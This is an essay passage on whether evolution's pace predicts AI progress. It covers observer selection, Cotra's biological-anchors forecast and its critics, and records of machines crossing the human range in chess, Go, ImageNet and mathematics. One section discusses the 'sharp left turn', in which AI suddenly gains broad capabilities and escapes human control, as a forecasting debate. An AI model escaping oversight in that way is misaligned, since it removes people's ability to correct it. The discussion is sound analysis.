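The final stretch could have been easy even though only one species completed it. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) argue that people may have "pulled up the ladder" by taking over the niche and driving competitors, possibly including the Neanderthals, to extinction.

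Evidence that a trait evolved more than once can also disappear. Over a billion years ago, an ancestor of plants acquired a bacterium that let it photosynthesize, and biologists long considered this a unique event. Then they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella chromatophora* had separately acquired a similar structure about 90 to 140 million years ago. Scientists know of only three photosynthetic species in its genus, and if those had died out long ago, nobody would know about the second case. So a trait that seems to have evolved only once may not have been improbable, though this example can't show how hard human intelligence was to evolve.

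The animal evidence supports the evolutionary argument most strongly for the progress from worm-level to crow-level intelligence. It does not show whether going from crow-level to human intelligence mostly took time or required extraordinary luck.

### When a duration doesn't measure a speed

Observer selection also affects how we should interpret the time that evolution took. The economist Robin Hanson imagined a person with one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. With no time limit, the locks would take an average of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours to open. We hear only about people who open all five within the hour.

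In one successful attempt, the locks might take about 0.005, 0.087, 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours. The short times identify the two easy locks, but the three hard ones seem about equally difficult. Even a lock that normally took a million years to open would show a similar time in a successful attempt. *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026) makes this point about the origin of life, where the observed timing may be "a selection effect, not a rate measurement."

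Suppose intelligence requires one very improbable evolutionary step, and a planet stays habitable for 5.5 billion years. Without that time limit, the step might take an average of 100 billion years, or it might take 100 trillion. In either case, on the planets where the step happens in time, it takes about 2.75 billion years on average. Observers who estimated evolution's normal speed from their own planet's history would therefore get about the same answer on average in both cases, although evolution is a thousand times slower in the second.

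If evolution was lucky, its usual pace was even slower than Moravec thought, so engineers' speed advantage should be larger. But luck also weakens the reason to expect engineers to succeed soon, since evolution would usually have failed at the same task.

However, the timing of our appearance limits how much luck evolution could plausibly have needed. If intelligence requires *n* improbable steps in sequence, the chance of completing them by time *t* is roughly proportional to *t*^*n*. Humans appeared after about 4.4 billion of Earth's 5.5 billion habitable years, or 80% of the way through. With seven such steps, 0.8^7, or 21%, of the planets that ever produce intelligence would do so this early. With 100 steps, only about two in ten billion would.

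Shulman and Bostrom therefore rule out hundreds of separate improbable steps. They also infer that at most one such step probably occurred in the six million years since our last common ancestor with chimps. Mills and colleagues say the most popular candidates are the origins of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. Nearly all of Moravec's table falls between the origins of animals and *Homo sapiens*, so the growth of nervous systems from worms to apes may be fairly typical of evolution, though the step from apes to people might not be.

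Carter thought the timing suggested that intelligence evolved on Earth by luck. If intelligence normally evolved much faster than it did here, we would expect to find ourselves on a younger Earth. If it normally took about as long as Earth stays habitable, that would be a coincidence, because the Sun's lifespan has no obvious connection with the pace of evolution. The remaining possibility was that intelligence normally takes far longer to evolve than Earth had available.

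Mills and colleagues propose an explanation for why humans took so long to evolve that doesn't rely on luck. The early Earth may have been unfit for complex cells, animals and people, so each had to wait until the environment changed. The researchers don't claim to have disproved Carter's account, but if theirs is correct, some of the billions of years were spent waiting for suitable conditions, such as enough oxygen in the atmosphere. Engineers don't have to wait for these conditions, so counting those years would exaggerate how much faster engineering is than evolution.

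Shulman and Bostrom conclude that observer selection weakens the evolutionary argument without crippling it. Their conclusion is reasonable if the argument is that intelligence isn't extremely hard to produce. A numerical comparison of speeds requires more evidence, because it depends on how long evolution usually takes, and we have only one planet's record.

### Learning that dies with the animal

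Most of what an animal learns during its life is lost when it dies. Its young inherit its genes, which have far too little capacity to record what a brain has learned. People also pass on some of their knowledge through speech, teaching and writing.

Quintin Pope used this difference in 2023 to argue against expecting a "sharp left turn", in which AI suddenly becomes much more capable in many fields and escapes human control. People who expect this often cite human history, in which our ancestors' abilities grew slowly for millions of years and then grew rapidly. Pope's essay won a $50,000 first prize in a contest held by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, according to Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*.

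Pope assumed that a brain makes two small learning updates a second, which comes to about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation. Genes get one update in the same time. If culture preserves one part in 10,000 of what people learn, each generation passes on the equivalent of 120,000 updates, so culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution. On this account, the sudden human rise didn't require a sudden improvement in brains, because brains were already learning quickly and culture preserved some of what they learned after people died.

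The figure of 100,000 is only an illustration. It depends on counting one small change in a brain as equal to one generation's change in the genes of a whole species, and nobody knows how the two really compare.

Pope argued that AI has no comparable limit to remove. Developers put most of their computing power into training a single large network, instead of training millions of small ones, deleting everything they have learned and slightly adjusting the starting design. He accepted that AI progress might still speed up suddenly if AI systems did AI research or collected their own training data. But he considered these mechanisms different from evolution's, and concluded that people shouldn't use evolution at all to forecast how fast AI will develop.

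One critic replied that animals had never relied on genes alone. Young animals imitate their parents, and in parts of a monkey's brain about 10% of the neurons respond both when the monkey acts and when it sees another do the same. If animals could already pass on what they learned, gaining that ability may not explain the human rise. Culture might instead have started a new kind of evolution, in which ideas competed and spread, and people discovered fire and specialised trades. A reader answered that imitation shows an animal what to do but not why it works. A weaker form of Pope's argument survives the critic's objection, because animals could pass on skills without steadily improving them over generations.

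Another critic accepted that culture mattered but rejected the conclusion that evolution provides no evidence. The critic argued that if civilisation had developed steadily over millions of years, we would probably expect AI to progress more gradually, so the history we observe should also affect our expectations. The critic also thought AI systems training better AI systems would closely resemble people teaching people. This is a fair objection to Pope's strongest claim, but we can't predict the size of the next sudden rise from one example.

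The claim that AI has already removed the limit is also doubtful. A person could explain something new to GPT-4, open a fresh conversation and find that the model had not retained it. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, argues that people's ability to keep learning on their own is separate from the usual ways of improving AI. People have basically the same brains as they did 100,000 years ago, but they have gone from stone tools to nuclear weapons. Byrnes expects a major change if AI systems gain this kind of open-ended learning, although he doesn't consider human evolution a great analogy for advanced AI.

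Chatbots can now save notes between conversations, and developers train new models partly on what older models have written. AI systems can therefore pass on some of what they learn, but nobody knows how much more they could gain by doing it better.

Byrnes's example also shows that Moravec's scale depends on how progress is measured. People's brains barely grew in the last 100,000 years, but their technology advanced more than that of all earlier animals combined. Anyone who extends the comparison to modern people has to specify whether it includes only their brains or also what they have learned from one another.

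### Starting from human work

Moravec's table puts the computers of 1940 level with wormlike animals. But the people who designed those computers had brains with 100 billion neurons and could build on centuries of mathematics. Later engineers copied part of animal vision into their networks, and language models learned from human writing. Some of the progress in machines therefore depended on what evolution and culture had already produced.

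A scribe might take a month to copy a book that took its author ten years to write. That is 120 times as fast, but we wouldn't expect the scribe to write a sequel in a month. Likewise, a language model can learn in months what people took centuries to work out, without being able to make new discoveries at that pace.

Machines gained abilities quickly partly because intelligent people engineered them. This undermines the claim that engineering is millions of times better than natural selection at creating intelligence from scratch, because engineering has always depended on intelligence that already existed.

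Evolution also builds on its past, as mammals inherited eyes from earlier animals. Moravec's 570 million years include the evolution of the eye, but his 65 years of computing exclude the evolution of the people who built the computers. Including it would add 570 million years to the machines' side and make the two processes about equally fast. That total isn't much use either, since it hides how quickly engineers now work.

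Forecasts of AI progress depend heavily on whether machines can keep improving quickly once they have learned what people can teach them. AlphaZero became superhuman at chess without studying human games, which suggests that they sometimes can. But people designed it and gave it the rules, and every game ended in a clear result. In fields where a program can't easily check its results, its progress could slow much more once it runs out of human examples.

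### Years, generations and trials

Calendar years are less suitable for comparing evolution with engineering than for predicting when a machine will be ready. Evolution can proceed only as fast as animals grow up and reproduce, while engineers can produce many versions of a program in the time a child takes to reach adulthood.

In a made-up example, a lineage takes six million years to improve at some task, with 25 years to a generation and 100,000 individuals in each generation. Engineers take six years to make the same improvement, releasing a version every three months and testing a million variants for each version.

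| Unit | Evolution | Engineers | How many times more evolution needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 6 million | 6 | 1 million |
| Generations or versions | 240,000 | 24 | 10,000 |
| Individuals or variants tested | 24 billion | 24 million | 1,000 |

For the same achievement, engineers are a million, ten thousand or a thousand times as fast as evolution, depending on the measure. The last ratio also depends heavily on how expensive the tests are. If the engineers could afford to test only ten variants of each version, they would test 240 in total, and the ratio would rise to 100 million.

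Which of these figures to use depends on the question. Someone planning for the arrival of a technology needs calendar time, while someone comparing how well two methods use their trials should count trials. Even then, one animal's life isn't equivalent to one run of a program, because the animal may learn for decades and the program may finish in a second.

The choice of unit can reverse the result. A language model may train for only months, but it uses far more text than a person could read in thousands of lifetimes. It therefore learns language in less time than a child but needs many more words. Counting computation would account for longer runs and larger brains, but the differences in aims and starting points would remain.

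### What evolution still proves

Human brains prove that human-level intelligence is physically possible. This would be true even if only one planet in 10^1000 ever produced such intelligence, and it doesn't depend on how we measure evolution's speed. But the existence of human brains doesn't by itself show that an ordinary computer could do the same at an affordable cost.

The existence of brains shows that intelligence is possible, but not when engineers will be able to build it. People watched birds fly for thousands of years before the first powered aeroplane flew in 1903. Besides the example of birds, engineers needed light engines and a good understanding of wings. Moravec's phrase "in short order" therefore needs evidence about the state of engineering.

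Once nervous systems existed, undirected evolution produced good memory, flexible learning and tool use independently in octopuses and crows. This gives engineers some reason to expect that these abilities don't depend on a single design that is almost impossible to find. The evidence is weaker for specifically human abilities, since no other living species has reached the same level.

Moravec was also right that computer memory grew far faster in calendar time than nervous systems did. This claim concerns only the speed of growth, so it holds even if machines had intelligent designers and evolution had no aim.

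## Counting computation instead of years

Evolution can look a thousand or a million times slower than engineering, depending on whether one counts trials or calendar years. Counting computation avoids that choice. If someone could add up every operation that nervous systems performed while human intelligence evolved, the total might indicate how much computation engineers need to produce something similar.

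Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy used estimates of computation to help forecast transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) compares the computation needed to train such a system with several biological quantities, which she calls anchors.

### From nematodes to 10^41

The evolution anchor is the computation that all nervous systems performed between the first neurons and modern humans. Cotra multiplied three rough numbers:

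- Neurons have existed for about 600 million years, which she rounded to 10^16 seconds.
- About 10^21 animals were alive at any moment. This is the middle of an estimate for nematodes, which are tiny worms.
- Each animal performed about 10^4 FLOP a second, roughly one for each of a nematode's 7,500 or so synapses.

10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP per second = 10^41 FLOP

Six hundred million years is closer to 2 × 10^16 seconds than to 10^16. Using the larger figure would double the total, but this hardly matters because estimates of the number of nematodes range from 10^20 to 10^22.

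Alexander's 2022 review of the forecast, *Biological Anchors*, describes all other animals as a rounding error in this sum, but Cotra's figures don't support that. Seven billion people at 10^15 FLOP a second each perform 7 × 10^24 FLOP a second, about 70% as much as the nematodes. Cotra left people out because there were so few of them for most of evolutionary history, while tiny animals were probably always about as common as now.

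Her lifetime anchor counts only the computation one brain does while growing up. It comes to 10^24 FLOP, in the middle of Erdil's later range. The evolution anchor is 10^17 times as large. Engineers only have to match the computation of a childhood if a newborn's brain is a fairly ordinary learning system, but they may have to repeat evolution's search if human intelligence depends mostly on the brain design it produced.

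Cotra raised the lifetime figure a thousandfold, partly because AI systems need far more examples than people do. She also gave less weight to amounts of computation that companies could already afford, reasoning that if those amounts were enough, somebody would have built such a profitable system by then. That moved her median to 10^28.

Her other anchors use the size of the genome or a neural network about as powerful as a brain. The neural network anchors differ in how long the system must act before it gets feedback on its performance.

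| Anchor | Median FLOP with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, feedback after about half a minute | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, feedback after about nine hours | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, feedback after about a year | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any anchor | none given | 10% |

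### Fifty seconds of evolution

The largest published estimate for a training run is about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, for the company xAI's 2025 model Grok 4. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) has a newer but slightly lower figure, about 3 × 10^26 for the biggest runs of 2026. Using the larger number:

10^41 ÷ (5 × 10^26) = 2 × 10^14

The evolution anchor is 200 trillion times as large as Grok 4's training run. On Cotra's figures, animals performed 10^25 FLOP every second, so the training run used as much computation as 50 seconds of evolution.

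Systems trained with this much computation or less can already pass for human in short conversations and win gold medals in competition mathematics. Cotra made the same kind of comparison in 2020 with AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft. Its training took about 10^23 FLOP, less than evolution used in one second. If AI needed as much computation as evolution, AlphaStar would have been only about as capable as the first jellyfish-like animals with neurons.

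So the evolution anchor can't be a good estimate of what these skills require. It can still be an upper bound on what engineers need, even if they need 200 trillion times less than its 10^41 FLOP. Better methods explain only a small part of the gap. If training became three times as efficient each year from 2020 to 2025, matching Grok 4's run with 2020 methods would take about 10^29 FLOP, still some 800 billion times less than the anchor.

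Because these systems learned from human writing, the small amount of computation they needed doesn't show how much it would take to produce intelligence without human examples. No one has built transformative AI yet, and the abilities still missing could require much more computation.

Nobody will test the anchor by running 10^41 FLOP. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* estimates that a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP uses 83 gigawatt-hours of electricity, about four days' supply for Estonia. With equally efficient chips, 10^41 FLOP would take more than 150 million years of the world's present energy use. Even the paper's most expansive scenario for 2035 falls short of the anchor by a factor of about 300,000.

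### Whether the bound holds

Copying evolution would require simulating animals' surroundings, including food, predators and landscape, as well as their nervous systems. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objected that the calculation leaves out the computation needed to simulate those surroundings.

*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* goes further and counts operations by atoms, because natural selection acts on whole animals and, on this view, a neuron's activity has no special status over that of a heart or the weather. The essay arrives at 10^70 operations, but its inputs actually multiply to 10^60: 10^28 atoms per person, 10^10 people, a factor of 10^6 for everything else and 10^16 seconds, at one operation per atom per second. The corrected total is still 10^19 times Cotra's figure.

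Simulating every atom is surely unnecessary, since an engineer can replace a real pond with a crude simulated one. But nobody knows how crude the simulation can be before evolution stops producing intelligence. The bound also assumes that evolution would usually produce intelligence if it ran again, which is hard to know because of observer selection.

Other considerations suggest a lower estimate. Cotra noted that food and space determined how many animals there were, so the populations were probably much larger than an efficient search would need. Luck also decided many animals' fates, which made natural selection a noisy test of ability. In 2023 Ahuja and Schmidt re-examined the anchor and suggested a thermodynamic upper bound of 1.79 × 10^40 FLOP, a little under a fifth of Cotra's total.

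Cotra estimated about a 90% chance that the amount of computation in the evolution anchor, or less, would be enough, though she thought 75% was also defensible. The bound is therefore a judgement about how well engineers compare with natural selection, and the multiplication does not prove it.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, argued that the biological totals give forecasters almost no information. The essay is an imaginary dialogue, so he also invented his opponents' replies.

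Yudkowsky's main example is Moravec's forecast in *Mind Children* that supercomputers would match the brain's 10 trillion operations a second by about 2010, and that human-level AI would arrive with them. Japan's Earth Simulator passed that speed in 2002, not in 2008 as Yudkowsky says. This makes the forecast about AI look worse, since researchers had the hardware eight years earlier than Moravec expected and still didn't build human-level AI.

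Yudkowsky thinks that when human-level AI arrives depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Moravec could extend a graph of available computing power, but nobody had a graph of the other two.

Yudkowsky compares this with making predictions from energy use. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict human-level AI for the year when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy too differently. He argues that they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation seems reasonable only because we know less about how they use it. The same applies to evolution. Nematodes eating one another and engineers testing programs are both part of a search for better designs, but there is no reason for the two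 searches to require the same amount of computation.

Alexander illustrated the mistake with a Victorian scientist who notices that the Moon travels through space and concludes that a spaceship must be as big as the Moon. Ship length doubles about every 18 years, so the scientist extends the trend and predicts space travel in 2052, which is also Cotra's median date for transformative AI.

This is a strong objection to using 10^41 as a best guess, but a weaker one to using it as an upper bound. The brain runs on 20 watts, so 20 watts can be enough for human intelligence, although we can't infer from this how much power the first AI system will use. Similarly, if people could copy evolution completely, its total computation would be enough, however inefficient the method.

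Yudkowsky accepts part of this. He called an estimate of about 10^43 operations, from around 2006, predictably too high because researchers would find methods that need less computation than evolution. His imaginary opponent replies that he can't call an estimate too high and also deny that it is an upper bound. Yudkowsky concedes "some justice" in that, and suggests that anyone who insists on estimating from biology should imagine the required computation falling, as knowledge grows, from the amount evolution used towards the amount needed to run one brain.

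He also mostly expected GPT models to stop improving at about the level he imagined for GPT-4, even if they were scaled up with more computation. Later systems have gone well beyond GPT-4, though they used new training methods as well as more computation.

### What a loose bound is good for

Cotra argues in defence that even an expert very pessimistic about machine learning has little basis for being sure that a run of 10^41 FLOP would fail. In 2020 such a run would have been nearly 20 orders of magnitude beyond what anyone could reasonably afford, so most experts had never considered what it might do. Alexander found the total absurd as an estimate but thought it might still serve as an "extreme upper bound".

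Vanessa Kosoy, in a comment Alexander quotes, said this approach assumes that researchers always find the best algorithm soon after they have enough computing power to run it. They would then match biology with the same amount of computation if biology also uses the best algorithm, and with less if it uses a worse one. She doubted that performance would rise smoothly with computation across very different algorithms.

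Chess partly supports both sides. Paul Christiano, who advised Cotra, estimated that modern chess algorithms could have won the 1995 computer championship with a fiftieth of the winner's spending on computation. Modern hardware would have cut the cost by much more than a thousandfold, which makes computing power look more important. But he added that the old algorithms couldn't have reached the 2015 standard of play at any realistic scale. Forecasters will therefore give knowledge much less credit if they ask how cheaply people can repeat an old achievement than if they ask how people can reach a new one.

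An upper bound is of some use against the view that transformative AI is impossible or centuries away, but of little use for choosing between dates this century. According to *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, the evolution anchor alone reaches a 50% chance only in about 2090. Cotra's median of 2052 depended mostly on the anchors in the middle of her table.

### The 2026 review

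By February 2026, when Alexander wrote *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a date in the 2050s no longer seemed plausible to him, although most of Cotra's assumptions had done well. She had been roughly right about how much companies would spend and how quickly computing would get cheaper, and AI had improved fairly predictably as computation grew. Alexander gives the evolution anchor as 10^45, which doesn't match her report.

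Her largest error was in estimating algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the computation required. She assumed this requirement would halve every two to three years, an improvement of about 30% a year. Alexander puts the actual improvement at 200% a year, meaning that each unit of computation achieved three times as much as it had the year before.

Cotra had relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 program fell 44-fold in seven years. That is about 70% a year, more than twice the rate she used. She assumed slower progress because researchers can aim directly at a narrow test, whereas nobody could yet measure progress towards transformative AI. Alexander says later research instead found faster progress on hard tasks, where more improvements remain to be found. Cotra had warned that she had studied this part of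 the model least.

John Crox compared newer data with the forecasts of Cotra and of Tom Davidson, who updated her model in 2023. Both had expected effective computation, which combines more computing power with better methods, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but the newer figure was 10.7-fold. Over five years, the difference compounds to a factor of about 230. When Crox put the new figures into Davidson's model, the forecast date moved from 2043 to 2030.

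The corrected date of 2030 agrees with what many people now expect, but both could be wrong. Nobody has built transformative AI, so Cotra's forecast of 2052 hasn't failed as Moravec's forecast of 2010 did. The review shows that one of Cotra's inputs was badly wrong, and that correcting it gives a much earlier date by the same method.

### The rejoinder

One critic replied that Alexander was too generous. The critic argued that the computation inside nematodes has no bearing on how humans evolved, and that a method that produces such an anchor gives people reason to distrust the others. Alexander had argued that the extreme anchors cancel out and leave a sensible one in the middle. The critic compared this to an economist who defends a growth forecast by saying that it allows for both the return of Christ and the arrival of generous aliens, and that the two cancel out.

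The critic also explained when multiplying rough guesses works. If *n* independent guesses are each wrong by a factor of *f*, the errors partly offset one another, and the typical error in the product is:

*f*^√*n*

If five guesses are each wrong by a factor of two, their product is wrong by a factor of about five, which is often good enough. If each is wrong by a factor of 100, the product is wrong by a factor of about 30,000. If one guess is for the wrong quantity, the formula no longer applies.

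Alexander and the critic also disagreed about whether AI had entered the kind of new paradigm Yudkowsky had predicted. Alexander granted that since about 2024 systems have gained a lot from extra computation while they work on an answer, but he didn't count this as a new paradigm of that kind. The critic did, and thought it explained much of the recent acceleration, since GPT-5 probably used at most about ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, while earlier generations had each used about 100 times as much as the one before. A commenter answered that running a model for longer on each answer soon costs more than hiring a person, so it can't replace larger training runs for long.

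The critic judged Cotra's forecast bad and Yudkowsky's much better. Yudkowsky did expect AI sooner than Cotra did, and events have so far favored his shorter timeline. But his criticism of the anchors is stronger than his forecasting record. He gave few dates that anyone could check, and Alexander says that existing methods improved faster than expected, not that researchers replaced them.

### How much the anchor matters

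A simple calculation separates the biological part of the method from the rest. Start with the 10^23 FLOP behind GPT-3 in 2020 and let effective computation grow at each of the two rates:

| Computation required | Years at 3.6-fold growth | Years at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 7 | 4 |
| 10^33 | 18 | 10 |
| 10^41 | 32 | 17 |

Growth would have to slow long before 10^41, because budgets and power supplies are limited. Cotra expected spending to grow more slowly after 2025, which is one reason her date was later than the middle row suggests. But the table shows that a bad anchor can change the result surprisingly little. Raising the requirement from 10^33 to 10^41, a factor of 100 million, adds about eight years at the faster rate. A threefold error in the growth rate changes the middle row by just as much.

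Most of the useful information in the forecast therefore came from trends in spending, chips and algorithms, none of which depend on biology. The anchors only estimated how much computation transformative AI would need, and better data on growth can't show whether that estimate is right. If effective computation passes 10^33 around 2030 and the world looks much the same, the growth figures will still be correct, but the comparison with brains will have failed, as it did for Moravec.

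## How long machines have taken to cross the human range

Comparisons with the brain can't tell us when machines will match people, but we can measure how long machines took to cross the human range on tasks they have already mastered. AI Impacts (2020) published studies of five such tasks:

| Task | Bottom of the range | Top of the range | Years from first attempt to bottom | Years from bottom to top |
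|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | New player | Highest human rating | About 0 | 49 (1957–2006) |
| Checkers | Novice | World champion | 5 to 10 | 33 to 38 (1956 or 1961–1994) |
| Go | New player | Top-ranked professional | Under 19 | Over 30 (before 1987–2017) |
| StarCraft | Someone who has just learned the game | Strong professional | About 0 | About 20 (1998–2018) |
| Naming objects in ImageNet photographs | Untrained adult | Practised adult | Over 14 | 3 (2012–2015) |

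The word "beginner" covers very different people here. Someone learning chess is new to the game, but the untrained adults who looked at photographs had been seeing and naming things all their lives.

### Chess ratings by year

Chess has the best records because players have numerical ratings, called Elo ratings, based on their results. If an opponent's rating is *D* points higher than a player's, the player's expected score per game is:

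expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(*D*/400))

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts a beginner's Elo rating at about 800 and the highest human rating, which Magnus Carlsen reached in 2014, at 2882. With a gap of 2,082 rating points, a beginner could expect to score about one point in 160,000 games against Carlsen, counting a win as one point and a draw as half.

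Most of the machine ratings come from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which has ranked programs since 1984. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* gives the first program on its list, and AI Impacts gives the others:

| Year | Program | Rating | Average gain per year since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Bernstein's program | About 800 | |
| 1984 | Novag Super Constellation | 1631 | 31 |
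| 2006 | Rybka 1.2 | 2902 | 58 |
| 2020 | Best program on the Swedish list | 3558 | 47 |

From 1957 to 2006, programs gained about 43 rating points a year. By 2020 the best program was rated 676 points above Carlsen's peak, so Carlsen could expect to score about two points in 100 games against it. That score is approximate because the programs on the Swedish list mostly play one another, and their ratings may not match human ones exactly.

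Programs seem to have improved almost twice as fast after 1984 as before, but this depends on which machines we compare. The table uses the Super Constellation, a home chess computer with a 4 MHz processor. Belle, which had chips designed for chess, had earned the title of US master in 1983, which requires a rating of 2200. If the table used Belle instead, it would show programs gaining 54 points a year before 1983 and 31 a year from then until 2006.

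The 49-year crossing time is also uncertain at both ends. AI Impacts took the 1957 rating from a graph in Moravec's book *Robot* (1999), which gives no source for it. Another graph, by L. Stephen Coles, puts a machine above 1000 around 1950, but the first program that could play complete chess was Bernstein's, in 1957. If that program was worse than a beginner, the crossing may have started as late as 1967, when the program MacHack was beating human players.

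Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, but winning one match doesn't prove that it was the stronger player overall. AI Impacts therefore counted the crossing as complete only when a program's rating was higher than any person's. The latest start and earliest finish give 30 years, so programs took between 30 and 49 years to cross the human range in chess.

### Other games

The date when checkers programs reached beginner level is approximate. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) describes how Arthur Samuel showed his program on television in 1956, and how IBM's share price reportedly rose 15 points when the company demonstrated the program to shareholders. The program's 1962 win against Robert Nealey, who became Connecticut champion four years later, is better evidence of its skill. The date when programs matched the best human is also approximate, since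 Chinook won the title in 1994 without ever beating Tinsley. Researchers worked out how to play checkers perfectly in 2007, so programs went from matching the best human to perfect play in only 13 years.

*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies on informed guesses about early Go programs, which had no official ratings because they rarely played in tournaments. By 1987 these programs seem to have been better than beginners. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player. That October, a new version beat the May version in 89 of 100 games, so it was probably stronger than Ke Jie even if the May version would normally have won only slightly more than 11% of its games against him.

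Go programs spent decades climbing through the lower ranks before they improved rapidly. Scott Alexander pointed out on his blog, Slate Star Codex, that they went from never having beaten a professional to beating Lee Sedol in about six months. Anyone who started watching in 2015 would have missed the decades of slower progress and thought that machines crossed the human range in Go very quickly.

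The StarCraft figure is less reliable. Korzekwa (2020) learned from people who write StarCraft programs that, from the game's release in 1998, a program could probably beat someone who had just learned to play. In 2018 DeepMind's AlphaStar beat the professional MaNa, who had finished about 13th in that year's championship series. Korzekwa gives the crossing time as about 21 years, although the dates are 20 years apart. The 1998 date is for the original StarCraft, but AlphaStar and MaNa played StarCraft II, which came out in 2010. MaNa wasn't the best player in the world, so 2018 marks a high professional level rather than the top of the human range. How AlphaStar compares with people also depends on whether it may give commands faster than a person can.

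*AI Performance on Human Tasks* adds limit Texas hold 'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. Programs took 18 years to go from better than the average person (Loki, in 1997) to practically unbeatable (Cepheus, in 2015). But being unbeatable is a higher standard than beating the best people. Polaris, a program developed in 2007, narrowly lost to two professionals and beat a team of six, so programs took only about a decade to go from above average to professional level.

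Some apparently quick crossings cover only the top of the range. AI Impacts estimates that IBM's Watson took two or three years to get from the level of a weaker champion of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* to beating Ken Jennings in 2011, but guesses that crossing the whole human range would have taken at least ten years.

### Photographs and eye disease

ImageNet's short crossing time is based on very few people's scores. For AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), the researchers and a few friends tried the task themselves, with no time limit. The five participants scored between 74% and 89%, with a median of 81%. Programs first beat the median participant's 19% error rate in 2012, when the Toronto network got 15.3% wrong.

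For the top of the range, AI Impacts used the better of two people who had practised the categories. That person got 5.1% of 1,500 photographs wrong. In 2015 a network by Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft got about 4.5% wrong.

Programs would have entered the human range in about 2011 if we used the worst of the five untrained people instead of the median, and in 2014 if we used the best. The crossing time could therefore be from one to four years.

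The upper end is also less precise than it looks. With 1,500 photographs, the standard error of a 5.1% error rate is:

√(0.051 × 0.949 ÷ 1,500) ≈ 0.6 percentage points

The practised person's true error rate could easily have been anywhere between about 4% and 6.2%. Microsoft first claimed to have beaten people in February 2015, with an error rate of 4.94%, which is too close to the person's measured 5.1% to show which was better. By December Microsoft had reached 3.6%, which was clearly better than this person's rate. But nobody knows how well the most talented people could do after years of training, because few people practise naming ImageNet photographs.

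The contest is also a narrow test of vision. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* describes another study from 2011, in which people and a program had to sort images into two categories according to how shapes were arranged. After the same amount of training, people were wrong 13.7% of the time and the program half the time, which is no better than guessing. The program couldn't use relations such as symmetry or whether one shape was inside another.

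Diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, is an example of a medical skill. Doctors diagnose it from photographs of the back of the eye. Two numbers describe how well they do this: sensitivity is the share of diseased eyes that they detect, and specificity is the share of healthy eyes that they correctly clear. Johnson, in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, compared programs with the average of 14 eye specialists:

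| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Average specialist | 82% | 95% |
| First program, 1996 | 88.4% | 83.5% |
| Google's program, 2016 | 97.5% | 93.4% |

Johnson estimates that programs took about ten years to go from just below specialist level to slightly above it, but the two programs date from 1996 and 2016, 20 years apart. The 2016 program's specificity was still a little below the specialists' average, although its much higher sensitivity probably more than makes up for that. Several programs from the years between had lower specificity than the 1996 one, perhaps because researchers tested them on different collections of photographs.

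The 20 years cover only the last part of the human range, because the first program was already close to specialist level. Johnson gives no scores for untrained people, so it is unclear when a program first matched a beginner.

### What this does to Moravec's paradox

In a simple version of the paradox, chess is easy for machines and seeing is hard. Whether that is true depends on which part of the human range we look at. Machines reached beginner level 55 years earlier in chess than on ImageNet (1957 and 2012), but they reached the top of the human range only nine years earlier (2006 and 2015).

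Chess programs played like beginners almost as soon as they could play, then took decades to become champions. Image programs took a long time to match an ordinary adult but overtook a practised one soon afterwards. The figure of over 14 years for reaching the bottom of the human range counts from 1998, the date of the first network of a similar kind that AI Impacts mentions. Counting from the block-finding robots of the 1960s, machines took about half a century to get there.

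This seems to support Alexander's idea that machines should cross the human range slowly on recent skills and quickly on ancient ones. People's brains were already good at seeing, so even untrained adults did well, and nearly as well as the best.

However, practised adults do better than untrained ones on ImageNet mainly because they know more about categories such as dog breeds. Humans didn't evolve to tell a Norfolk terrier from a Norwich terrier. Machines spent the long period before 2012 mostly getting better at seeing, which is an ancient skill, and then crossed the human range in three years mostly by learning names for things, which is a recent one. So ImageNet doesn't show that machines cross the human range quickly in ancient skills. Testing that would require starting with people who are bad at seeing itself, such as infants, and no contest has included them.

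The comparison casts doubt on using a machine's first success to predict its later progress. Chess programs improved more slowly than a programmer could reasonably have expected in 1957, when the first complete program already played like a person. Image recognition improved faster than it was reasonable to expect in 2010, when the best ImageNet program still got 28.2% of photographs wrong, worse than any of AI Impacts' five volunteers.

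### Competition mathematics

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) sets six problems each year for contestants under 20, worth 42 points in total. Google's AI solved four of the problems in 2024, enough for a silver medal, but it took two to three days, while human contestants get nine hours, according to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026). In 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google each solved five problems and scored 35, exactly enough for gold. Five human contestants got full marks that year.

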